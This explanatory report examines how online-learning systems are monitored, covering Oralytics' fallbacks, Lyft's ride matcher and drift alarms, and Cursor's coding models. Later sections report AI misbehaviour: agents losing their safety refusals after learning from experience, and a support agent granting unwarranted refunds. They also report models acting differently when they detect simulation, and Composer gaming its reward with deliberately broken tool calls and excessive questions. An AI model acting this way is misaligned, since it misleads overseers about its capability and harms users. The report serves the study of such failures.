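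Keeping the design fixed also preserved a weakness in the timing of prompts. Participants stated their usual brushing times at the start, and the system used those times throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and brushing. The paper says the system sent prompts at the stated times, while Trella and colleagues write that it sent them up to an hour earlier. The agent could not correct the timing because it could learn only whether to send a prompt, not when. A rule for adjusting the times would have been compatible with registration if the team had specified it in advance.

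### Three fallback methods

The team prepared for three kinds of failure:

- **The phone doesn't get new decisions.** It follows the most recent schedule it has.
- **The agent can't produce a schedule.** The system fills one with random decisions, each with a 0.5 probability of a prompt.
- **Data for an update are missing or malformed.** The system stores what it has but leaves it out of the learning.

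The first method works because the agent prepares a full 70-day schedule for each participant every morning. It uses current information for that day's two decisions. For the next 13 days, it reuses the latest brushing average and assumes the participant hasn't opened the app. After that, it treats the information as too old to use and sends each prompt with probability 0.5.

The schedule also meant that participants who never opened the app again would still get prompts, even though the app downloads new decisions only when someone opens it. Staff texted anyone who hadn't opened the app for five days and phoned them if they still hadn't opened it after another five days.

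Microsoft's SOL falls back on a cautious choice, running the processor at its normal speed. Oralytics falls back on sending each prompt with probability 0.5, which is more often than the agent usually sent them. But this fallback needs no information about the participant, and it gives researchers the most even comparison between sending a prompt and not sending one. Analysts also know the probability used for each decision, provided the log records when the system made the schedule.

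### Red, yellow and green

Trella and colleagues sort problems into three severity levels. Red problems, such as far too many prompts or a database that stops saving, harm participants or make the data less useful. Yellow problems impair the agent's learning or its choices, but a fallback protects the participants. Green problems only need to be documented so that analysts can allow for them later. A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one. For example, an outage would have left participants with no prompts without the stored schedules.

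Software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault, but staff checked for the most serious problems, classed as red, by looking at a dashboard each day. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had run out of time to automate those checks. The staff never found a probability outside its bounds or an unreasonable number of prompts.

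MiWaves, the cannabis trial, automated these checks and did have a red problem. Its cloud computer twice ran so low on memory that the software crashed. The team added memory and an alarm. The alarm later went off once, and the team added more memory.

One yellow problem in Oralytics appeared only as the trial grew. The agent requested data on each participant's app use from a central program, which limited requests per minute. Once enough people had joined, the agent exceeded the limit and received an empty reply it couldn't read. Engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

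The published green incident looks more serious than its label because it could leave participants without prompts. Early in the trial, staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent was working, but the central program had timed out before all the schedules were ready and had sent blank ones to some phones. Those phones presumably didn't use their stored schedules because they had received new ones, even though the new ones were blank. A check that rejected blank schedules might have prevented this. The engineers fixed the fault the next business day. The agent's team classed the incident as green because their own software was not at fault and they only had to document it.

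### The incident record

Trella and colleagues list seven numbered issues that affected the agent's software:

| Issue | Date | Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 October 2023 | Could not read the agent's database | 1 | Random schedule |
| 2 | 16–17 November 2023 | Agent's service was down | 23 each day | Last schedule on the phone |
| 3 | 17 November 2023 | Could not read the agent's database | 1 | Random schedule |
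| 4 | 25–30 November 2023 | Could not get data on app use | 1 each day | Data left out of learning |
| 5 | 15–16 December 2023 | Could not get data on app use | 1 each day | Data left out of learning |
| 6 | 24–25 January 2024 | Agent's service was down | 24 each day | Last schedule on the phone |
| 7 | 21 February 2024 | Could not read the agent's database | 5 | Random schedule |

The original gives the year as 2024 for five of the dates in issues 4 and 5, which must be a misprint because the trial had ended by then.

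The incidents affected 109 participant-days, counting each affected participant once per day, or about 2% of the trial. The two outages account for 94 of them. Trella and colleagues argue that without the fallbacks, engineers would have had to improvise changes to the agent during the trial. The record supports this, since each fault triggered a response they had already chosen, but it doesn't show how well participants brushed on the affected days.

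The list omits a larger loss. Because of an engineering fault, the system saved the data for 7 of the 79 participants (9%) incorrectly, and the researchers could not use any of it. By the team's own definition, damage to the scientific value of the data is a red problem. The three fallbacks keep prompts going and keep bad data out of the learning, but they can't recover a record that the system saved wrongly. Ghosh and colleagues also mention that the toothbrush had no memory of its own, so some sessions were permanently lost when it could not connect.

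Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten participants from their analysis because synchronisation faults had caused messages to arrive outside the intended 70 days. They don't say whether old schedules were responsible. But a 70-day schedule made on a participant's 40th day would run until day 109, so a system that uses such schedules needs a reliable way to cancel the rest when the participant finishes.

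### Had the agent really learned?

An agent can change its policy every week without learning anything true. To look for learning, Trella and colleagues divided the agent's estimate of a prompt's benefit by its standard deviation. For example, an estimate of 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 3 seconds gives a score of 2. In some contexts, this score rose steadily during the trial, as it would if the agent were learning that prompts worked.

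But a score can rise by chance, because the agent chooses at random and then learns from the results of its own choices. The researchers therefore measured how often chance would produce the same pattern. They used the trial data to model each of the 72 remaining participants, including how likely the person was to brush and for how long. Then they picked one context and altered the models so that a prompt had no effect there on average, while keeping its effects elsewhere as close as possible to the original estimates. They simulated the whole trial 500 times with these models, using the real start dates and Sunday updates, and compared the simulated scores with the real ones.

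They did this for 16 contexts. One was an evening when the participant had averaged only 28 seconds of good brushing over the past week, had received prompts 20% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The real score rose above the simulated ones, which suggests the agent had found a real benefit. The score also rose in another context, a morning with the same poor brushing, prompts 45% of the time and no use of the app. But the simulated scores looked almost the same, so this rise was probably due to chance.

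The agent also seems to have learned when prompts don't help. The agent's score fell by more than chance would explain on mornings when participants had averaged about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app the day before.

The test is useful because the agent's own confidence can't be used to tell the two rising scores apart. However, examining 16 contexts makes it more likely that at least one will show a striking result by chance. The simulation also assumes that a prompt never makes brushing worse. The researchers considered such an effect nonsensical, although the pilot data had pointed to it. If prompts do annoy some people into brushing less, the simulated trials leave that out.

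### Results and the second phase

Evidence that the agent learned something in particular contexts doesn't show that Oralytics improves brushing. Trella and colleagues left to later work the trial's main analysis, which compares brushing after a prompt with brushing after none. Every participant used Oralytics, so even that analysis can't compare people who had the app's coaching with people who didn't.

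A second trial can compare brushing with and without Oralytics coaching, because everyone records their brushing with an electronic toothbrush but only one group receives the coaching. DecenTrialz's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230 people at two community clinics in California, with a start in January 2026 and an end in September 2027. The team had originally planned to begin in spring 2025. Veeva's page of the same name lists the main outcome as the change over 19 weeks in how closely participants follow the recommended frequency and duration of brushing.

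The new system also learns when to send prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues tested several methods on data from the first trial, including one that schedules a prompt at

μ − ασ,

where μ is the predicted brushing time, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and α sets how cautious to be. If the model expects someone to brush at 8:00, σ is 40 minutes and α is 1, the prompt goes out at 7:20. The less predictable the person, the earlier the prompt.

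Gullapalli and colleagues counted a prompt time as well placed if the participant brushed within the next three hours. Among the periods with brushing, participants' stated times were well placed in 42.5%, and times from the μ − ασ method in 52.4%. Subtracting the same amount of time from every prediction did about as well, at 53.8%. These figures assume that people would have brushed at the same times regardless of when prompts were sent. The team has since put adaptive timing into the second trial, and Gullapalli and colleagues report that its preliminary results agree with their tests.

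## Lyft's ride matching: telling useful learning from harmful drift

The Oralytics agent changed its policy once a week, which gave staff time to look at each version. Lyft's agent for matching drivers to passengers changes every few seconds, and it should behave differently on New Year's Eve than it did the week before. If engineers treated every change as a fault, they would switch the agent off on the days it helps most, so they need to tell the changes that improve the service from the ones that gradually harm it.

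### What a driver's position is worth

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works. The team started in early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted supply and demand, and Lyft introduced the new matcher in all its markets in late 2021.

Sending each passenger the nearest driver works badly when drivers are scarce. The nearest one may then be far away, and drivers who spend longer reaching each passenger serve fewer passengers, which makes drivers scarcer still. Lyft instead collects requests for a few seconds and matches them as a batch. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from the first passenger and 10 from the second, while driver B is 2 minutes from the first and 5 from the second. Sending B, the nearest driver, to the first passenger leaves A for the second and takes 2 + 10 = 12 minutes of driving in total, while the other pairing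 takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

For each batch, the software gives every possible pairing a weight and finds the set of pairings with the highest total weight, with each driver and passenger in at most one pairing. Lyft's engineers used to improve the matcher by choosing better weights. The learning agent now adjusts the weights, using an estimate of what each driver's position is worth.

This estimate, V(s), is the amount a driver in state s can expect to earn over the next few hours. The state includes the place, the time, and local supply and demand. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225. The weight of a trip is its advantage, which is how much better off the driver is for taking it:

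Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s)).

Here r is the expected fare, p is the probability that someone cancels, s′ is the driver's state at the destination, d is the length of the trip, and γ again reduces the weight of later earnings.

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $80, ignoring cancellations and γ. A trip to a suburb pays $20 and ends at a position worth $70, so its advantage is 20 + 70 − 80 = $10. A trip downtown pays $15 but ends at a position worth $90, so its advantage is $25. If the two passengers are competing for this driver, the matcher favours the one going downtown.

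### Learning from every trip

After each batch, the system updates its estimates with

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)),

where α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1, the trip downtown raises the value of the driver's starting position from $80 to $82.50. A driver who waits counts as having made a four-second trip that pays nothing, so places where drivers sit idle slowly lose value. The rule resembles the Q-learning in Microsoft's SmartOverclock, but it has no maximum over possible actions. It learns what drivers earn under the matching policy now in use.

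Many combinations of place, time and vehicle type have hardly any trips, so the system builds each value from shared parts, such as map squares and times of day. Each trip also changes the estimates for nearby places. Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep neural networks as too opaque for such a critical part of the business.

On New Year's Eve in Miami, demand increased and drivers were scarce. Without any input about the holiday, the system raised driver values well above the previous week's, then lowered them again within days.

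Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a matcher that, like Lyft's, uses learned driver values, but retrains them periodically. Azagirre and colleagues call Lyft's matcher the first documented one to learn in real time, though *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) makes a similar claim for a dispatch system in another large market.

### Switchback experiments

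An ordinary A/B test would give half of Lyft's users the new matcher and half the old one, but both halves share the same drivers. If the new matcher moves drivers to where passengers will soon need them, users of the old one also find cars more easily, and the test understates the benefit. The test could instead overstate the benefit if the new matcher took the best-placed drivers and left the old one with the rest. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) traces the problem to an assumption behind such tests that dispatching violates, because each assignment affects later riders and drivers.

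Lyft used switchback experiments instead, in which everyone in a market gets the same matcher at any given time and the company alternates between the two. Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified scheme in which the software randomly picks a matcher for one hour and uses the other for the next. A week later it reverses every assignment, so over the two weeks each matcher runs once in every hourly slot, such as Monday at 8 a.m. Analysts discard the data around each switch, as Luo and colleagues did when they alternated controllers in their cooling tests.

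One-hour periods were too short. The matcher can send drivers downtown only by giving them passengers who are going there, so most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. The team needed periods of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour ones, so each test had to run much longer to produce a clear result.

The final experiment lasted about a month and covered every region where Lyft operates. Requests that Lyft couldn't match with a driver fell by 13%, and passenger cancellations fell by 3%. The share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

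This is good evidence that the new matcher beat the old one. It is weaker evidence that learning in real time helped, because the old matcher did not use driver values at all. A third group with values learned from past data and then frozen would have shown how much the constant updating adds. The team also tested revised versions for more than a year before settling on one, so chance may have slightly inflated the chosen version's measured gains.

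### Trusting an algorithm that changes itself

Azagirre and colleagues write that "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself", which they think helps explain why such systems remain rare in critical operations. They had some reason for caution, because an early version of their algorithm overlooked some of the marketplace's complications and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

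The matcher can also affect unrelated parts of the company. Sébastien Martin, one of its designers, gives an example in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023). When a team tests a new pricing rule, the matcher adapts during the test, so the team can't easily tell which change caused the result. Martin also worries that people will find the algorithm harder to improve if they lose track of what it is doing.

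Evidence from experiments eventually persuaded the company. During each test, the team watched a dashboard on which each measure turned green if the new version did better than the old matcher and red if it did worse. On the day they found the winning version, every measure was green. Martin's conclusion that "there is literally no downside" is true of the measures on the dashboard at the time of the test. The values have changed continually since then, so the 2021 result does not show that all the later ones perform as well.

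### Four kinds of drift

A fall in performance after release can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

| What drifts | What changes | Example in ride matching |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The situations the agent encounters, or the accuracy of its readings | A new stadium produces more requests from one district |
| Environment | What follows from the same action in the same situation | Roadworks double the length of a common trip |
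| Reward | The score for the same outcome | The pricing team lowers airport fares |
| Policy | The action the agent chooses in the same situation | The matcher stops favouring trips to a suburb |

Researchers classify drift in different ways. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) uses "model drift" for changes in either the environment or the reward. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the world from errors in how the agent perceives it, and also counts new rules and human takeovers as drift.

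In a learning agent, the first three kinds normally cause the fourth. When roadworks lengthen a trip, the matcher should learn to value it less. The worry is a policy that drifts for no good reason, perhaps because of a bug or because the agent's own choices distort its data. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, cite an example from policing. An algorithm that sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes, and retrains on the crimes they record, can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. A ride matcher could do something similar if passengers in a badly served suburb stopped opening the app and the agent treated this as a lack of demand.

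Engineers can isolate policy drift by saving a set of past batches and running every version of the matcher on them. Since the inputs are identical, any difference in the matches comes from the policy. But engineers can't tell from saved batches whether the new matches are better, because different matches would have put the drivers in different places afterwards. They need another switchback experiment to find that out.

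Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. Zuniga and colleagues inserted faults into 1,918 simulated records of household tasks and trained models to find the cause. The models scored about 0.70 out of 1 at naming which of five parts of the system had gone wrong, but only about 0.49 at naming the mechanism, such as a misidentified object or a repeated action. Each record had one inserted fault, while a live ride market can have several faults at once.

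### Why standard monitoring expects a fixed model

Most monitoring methods come from settings where the model stays the same. The classic approach, as Zuniga and colleagues describe it, tracks one model's error rate against the correct answers and signals drift when the rate gets too high. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring, describes a second common method, which is to check whether live data still match developers' assumptions. Feng and colleagues adapt factory quality control to hospital AI but limit their monitoring methods to "locked" models, which nobody changes after approval.

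When a locked model's results change, the cause is something outside the model, such as the patients or the equipment, but a learning agent may itself be the cause. The agent can also mask a change in the world by adapting to it, so engineers may not notice the change until the agent can no longer compensate.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. Feng and colleagues discuss software that warns doctors when a patient's blood pressure is about to drop. The doctors treat the patient, the drop never happens, and the warning looks mistaken. The better the software, the faster its accuracy appears to decline. Similarly, if Lyft's matcher correctly sends drivers to an airport that is short of them, the shortage disappears, and so does the high value that justified sending them.

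An alarm triggered by any change in the matcher's values would therefore have gone off in Miami on New Year's Eve. It makes more sense to let the values change and monitor outcomes that should stay within limits, such as the share of requests with no driver. Practitioners have little official help with such choices. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, quote repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI after release.

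### A cumulative-sum alarm

Small declines are hard to see in any single batch of data, so quality engineers add them up. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + μ₀ − xₜ − k)

after each batch. Here xₜ is the result for batch t, μ₀ is the baseline and k is the slack, a shortfall small enough to ignore. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h.

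Suppose drivers normally accept 60% of the trips a company offers them, the slack is 0.02, and the threshold is 0.30. If acceptance falls to 55%, each batch adds 0.60 − 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.03, and the alarm goes off after ten batches. If acceptance falls to 50%, each batch adds 0.08, and the alarm goes off after four. A fall to 58% adds nothing, so only random variation could set off the alarm. Batches with acceptance above 58% reduce the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of them can't hide a later decline.

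The slack determines what size of decline the alarm detects best. The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends setting the slack to half the size of the shift that matters. A slack of 0.02 therefore suits a fall of 0.04, from 60% to 56%.

A lower threshold detects real declines sooner but causes more false alarms. Engineers measure this tradeoff with the average run length, the mean number of batches before an alarm, which should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real shift. SigmaXL, a statistics package, gives figures for a common design in which the slack is half a standard deviation and the threshold is five. This design detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 batches on average. Starting the sum halfway to the threshold cuts this to 6.4 but slightly increases false alarms, to about one every 430 batches.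 A company that used this second setting for 50 separate measures, with hourly batches, would get a false alarm roughly every nine hours, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Batch size matters as much as the threshold. If each batch in the example above contains 150 offers, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 12,000 batches. With 50 offers per batch, ten batches take only 500 offers to collect instead of 1,500, but the acceptance rate varies more by chance, and there is one false alarm in about 120 batches. A threshold that works in Los Angeles may therefore be useless in a small town. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) addresses the same problem in hospitals of different sizes by building each chart to give a chosen probability of a false alarm for that hospital and that measure.

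Ride demand also follows daily and weekly cycles. If acceptance is always lower at 3 a.m., a single baseline of 0.60 would set off an alarm most nights. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the normal result for each moment and applying the alarm to the difference between that prediction and the actual result. In their simulation of the blood-pressure software, the relationship between patients' readings and their later blood pressure changed at the 30th patient, and the alarm went off at the 35th.

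An alarm can't be quick if the outcome it monitors is slow to appear. A passenger's cancellation shows up within minutes, but drivers unhappy with their trips might take months to leave. For slow medical outcomes, Feng and colleagues suggest watching an earlier sign, such as survival after 5 days instead of 30. Similarly, a ride company could watch how many hours its drivers choose to work each week.

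### The previous version and a fixed reference

The baseline itself can drift. Suppose the company resets μ₀ each month to the previous month's average, and acceptance falls by one percentage point a month. Each month's results are only 0.01 below the baseline, which is less than the slack, so the alarm doesn't go off even as acceptance falls from 60% to 48% in a year. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, avoided this in a study of newborns' health by calculating the baseline from births in 2001 to 2004 and using it to monitor births in 2005.

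Release tests can fail in the same way. Suppose a company allows each new version to be up to 0.5 points worse than the one before, because differences that small are usually noise. Twenty releases could then lose 10 points in total without failing a check. Tightening the limit requires a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 59.5%, engineers would need about 150,000 offers for each version, even if every offer were independent of the others. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes fewer than 400. Engineers can therefore detect the accumulated loss far more easily by comparing the current version with the one from 20 releases ago than by comparing neighbouring versions.

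*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in software that diagnoses a disease. It measures the share of sick patients the software identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could be approved if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In the first simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from version to version. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% under a rule that compared each version only with its predecessor, but stayed at 78% under a rule that compared each version with the original.

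Comparing new versions only with the original is not enough either. In another simulation, the software started at 70%, improved for a while, and then alternately got worse and better. When each version was compared only with the original, the software ended at 75%, because a version could lose much of the improvement and still beat a weak starting point. Comparing only with the predecessor led to 80%. A third rule, which required each version to pass against every version approved before it, did well in both simulations, with 78% and 80%. Because it is more cautious, this rule does worse when updates are consistently good. In a simulation with rapid improvements, performance averaged 75% over the whole run, compared with 77% under the predecessor rule.

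These results assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the ranking of the versions change over time, the strict rule averaged 69%, slightly worse than never updating. Some bad versions had looked good when tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that methods for controlling such errors depend on data that don't change in character.

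For a ride company, last year's score is a poor reference because the market has changed since. Last year's version has to run again in today's market, alternating in switchback periods with the current version and the one before it. Each of the three versions would get 14 four-hour periods per week. Lyft's matcher also has no natural releases, unlike Cursor's coding model, which is tested before each release. Lyft's engineers would have to save a checkpoint at regular intervals and treat each checkpoint as a version.

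A frozen checkpoint of driver values also goes further out of date every month, so the learner could get worse and still outperform it. The old matcher is a steadier reference because it has no learned values to go stale. An absolute standard, such as a maximum share of requests with no driver, covers the case where all the versions get worse together.

### Harm outside the reward

All these comparisons need a measure other than the reward. Lyft's agent learns from drivers' earnings, but the company also checked cancellations, ratings and requests with no driver. These published measures are averages over all passengers. In the earlier example, the matcher preferred the passenger going downtown to the one going to the suburb. If it did this consistently, people who live in low-value areas might wait longer to get home while every average improved. Lyft or a regulator might find that unacceptable,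 but they could detect it only with a measure broken down by destination.

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues, looked for this kind of harm in language-model agents. It tested agents' safety before and after they learned from experience, without an attacker steering the learning. The tests covered four things an agent can change: its model's weights, its memory of past tasks, the tools it writes for itself, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

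Tests of programming skill would not have detected the harmful drift in two agents that learned from ordinary coding tasks. One spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved the strategies that worked. Afterwards, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful programs had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other optimised its workflow on programming exercises, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow wrote three answers and combined them, which looked innocuous, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer even when the details were harmful.

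In a third experiment, the agent did customer service and remembered which actions had earned high ratings. The researchers ran 100 rounds of simulated conversations and tested the agent's safety every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. A monitor based on ratings would have recorded this as progress. Models that retrained their own weights got worse gradually, over 200 training steps. A cumulative-sum alarm suits a gradual decline, but a sudden one also requires a limit on individual results.

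Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well before but hurt the customer or the company, though the rate varied by model. No model did this without the history. The cases were designed to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in real use. The customer-service experiment was also small, with ten test questions at each check.

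Repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one of the retrained models raised its score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%. Deleting the memory or restoring an old checkpoint would be more reliable, but the agent would also lose the useful things it had learned.

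Later work has found the same pattern. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had learned from experience with copies that had not. Learning raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7 to 47.2%. It also raised the number of safety failures from 833 to 1,105 in 3,435 attempts by each group, or from 24 to 32%. The benchmark searches for situations that lead to failure, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, though both groups faced the same search. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests safeguards for agents that write reusable skills. The system checks a skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent reuses it, and can retire the skill at the second check. That check matters because a skill that is harmless in the task it was written for can do damage in another. Shao and colleagues saw this with an agent that wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer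 data. The agent later used the tool on medical records and left in the ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

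## Cursor's coding models: when the reward and the wanted behaviour part

Shao and colleagues provoked bad habits in test agents. Cursor has seen comparable habits develop in a product that programmers use every day. Its code editor includes two language models that the company has trained on the reactions of live users: Tab, which suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer, which carries out whole tasks. (The editor took the name Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but most of what Cursor has published about these models uses the old name.)

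### When a suggestion pays

Tab makes a prediction whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The editor can show the prediction as a suggestion, and the user accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Tab has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code so far sometimes contains too little information for anyone to guess what comes next.

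One solution is a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, cite a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

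0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion has a positive average reward only when p is above 0.25. The average reward is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and −0.15 at p = 0.1. Engineers could set a different threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. If rejected suggestions carried no penalty, the model would do best by always suggesting something. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

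In September 2025, Cursor announced that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The acceptance rate should be read together with the drop in suggestions, because a model can raise its rate just by making only the suggestions that users are almost sure to accept. Suppose users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 30 of them. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Users would get as much help as before with fewer interruptions, provided that the accepted suggestions are helpful, but the published reward doesn't test whether the accepted code works.

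### Why Tab needs fresh data

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model's outputs are partly random, and after each one the training software adjusts the model's weights to make outputs that earned a positive reward more likely and outputs that earned a negative reward less likely. In symbols, the direction that raises the expected reward J fastest is

∇J = E[R ∇ log π(a | s)],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion (or no suggestion), π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives it, and R is the reward. The software can't calculate this average exactly, so it estimates it from what users accepted and rejected.

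The average has to be over the current policy's actions. Once the model's weights change, the existing data come from the previous policy. Engineers can correct for this by weighting old decisions by their propensities, as Microsoft's Decision Service does, but these corrections become erratic as the two versions differ more. Cursor instead releases the new version and collects fresh data from it. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would have handled about 25 to 33 million requests.

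### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a coding agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web, and one task can take hundreds of steps. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, which is why they added training on real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

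The cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and the training system uses them to update all the model's weights. Engineers then run the new version through test suites and release it if they find no significant regression. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions in a day. As with Tab, the short cycle keeps the data close to the current policy. It also lowers the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

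In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the uncertainty of the results. The first two measures resemble the user reactions a reward would draw on, so these gains may partly show that training improved what it was optimizing for.

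It is unclear how much Cursor still relies on this cycle. Its product page, *Composer*, still linked to the March post in December 2026. But *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's May announcement of the current version, credits harder simulated tasks and new training methods and doesn't mention learning from live users. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) describes a slower process. Users rate responses and add comments, Cursor classifies the weaknesses they report, and the team turns these into tests and training tasks for the next model. A/B tests show which checkpoint users prefer. Cursor and SpaceXAI have also jointly trained Grok 4.5, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include developers' interactions with agents. User feedback therefore still shapes the models, but people may now do more of the interpreting.

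The five-hour cycle may also suit future agents less well. In March, most users responded to a suggested edit within an hour. An agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often, though the user judges a finished piece of work. If each batch of training data closed after five hours, it would overrepresent quick tasks, as the Decision Service's tests on MSN overrepresented quick clicks.

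### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. A call with the wrong format is invalid and fails. Cursor's training software originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call, presumably because they looked like bad data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

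A simplified reward shows why. Let success earn 1 and failure cost 1. An honest attempt with success probability p has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A discarded example earns a reward of 0, so breaking the call has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever 2p − 1 is negative, or p is below one half. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, compared with 0 for a broken call.

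The model could learn to make broken calls without being directly rewarded for them. Each failed attempt at a hard task made the model less likely to attempt such tasks and more likely to do something else, including making a broken call, which the software never scored. Training methods often subtract the average reward from each result before using it. A discarded example then has the same effect as an average result, so training favours a broken call whenever the model would otherwise do worse than average.

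Discarding examples would also have distorted Cursor's records. Suppose Composer gets 100 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 100 hard ones with a 30% chance, and earns 1 for each success and -1 for each failure. If it attempts them all, it completes about 120 and earns an average reward of 0.2. If it makes a broken tool call on every hard task and gives up, it completes only about 90, but the average reward in the remaining data rises to 0.8, so a dashboard with only this average would show a large improvement.

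Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call costs 1, like any other failure, an honest attempt is better by

(2p − 1) − (−1) = 2p,

which is positive whenever success is possible at all. A smaller penalty would leave part of the incentive in place. With a penalty of 0.5, breaking the call would still pay on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

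Accidental errors are harder to train away, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward for a long task. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools just before that step and calculates how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder. This correction targets the step that went wrong, while the reward for the whole task still applies.

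### Too many questions

The fix removed only one way to score zero. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a response without an edit could not lose reward for bad code, so Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky.

If an edit that the user keeps earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, then, as with broken calls, the model earns more on average by asking whenever p, the probability that the user keeps the edit, is below one half. But Cursor couldn't respond by treating every question as a failure, because a penalty of 1 would have stopped Composer from asking anything. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous instead of rushing into edits.

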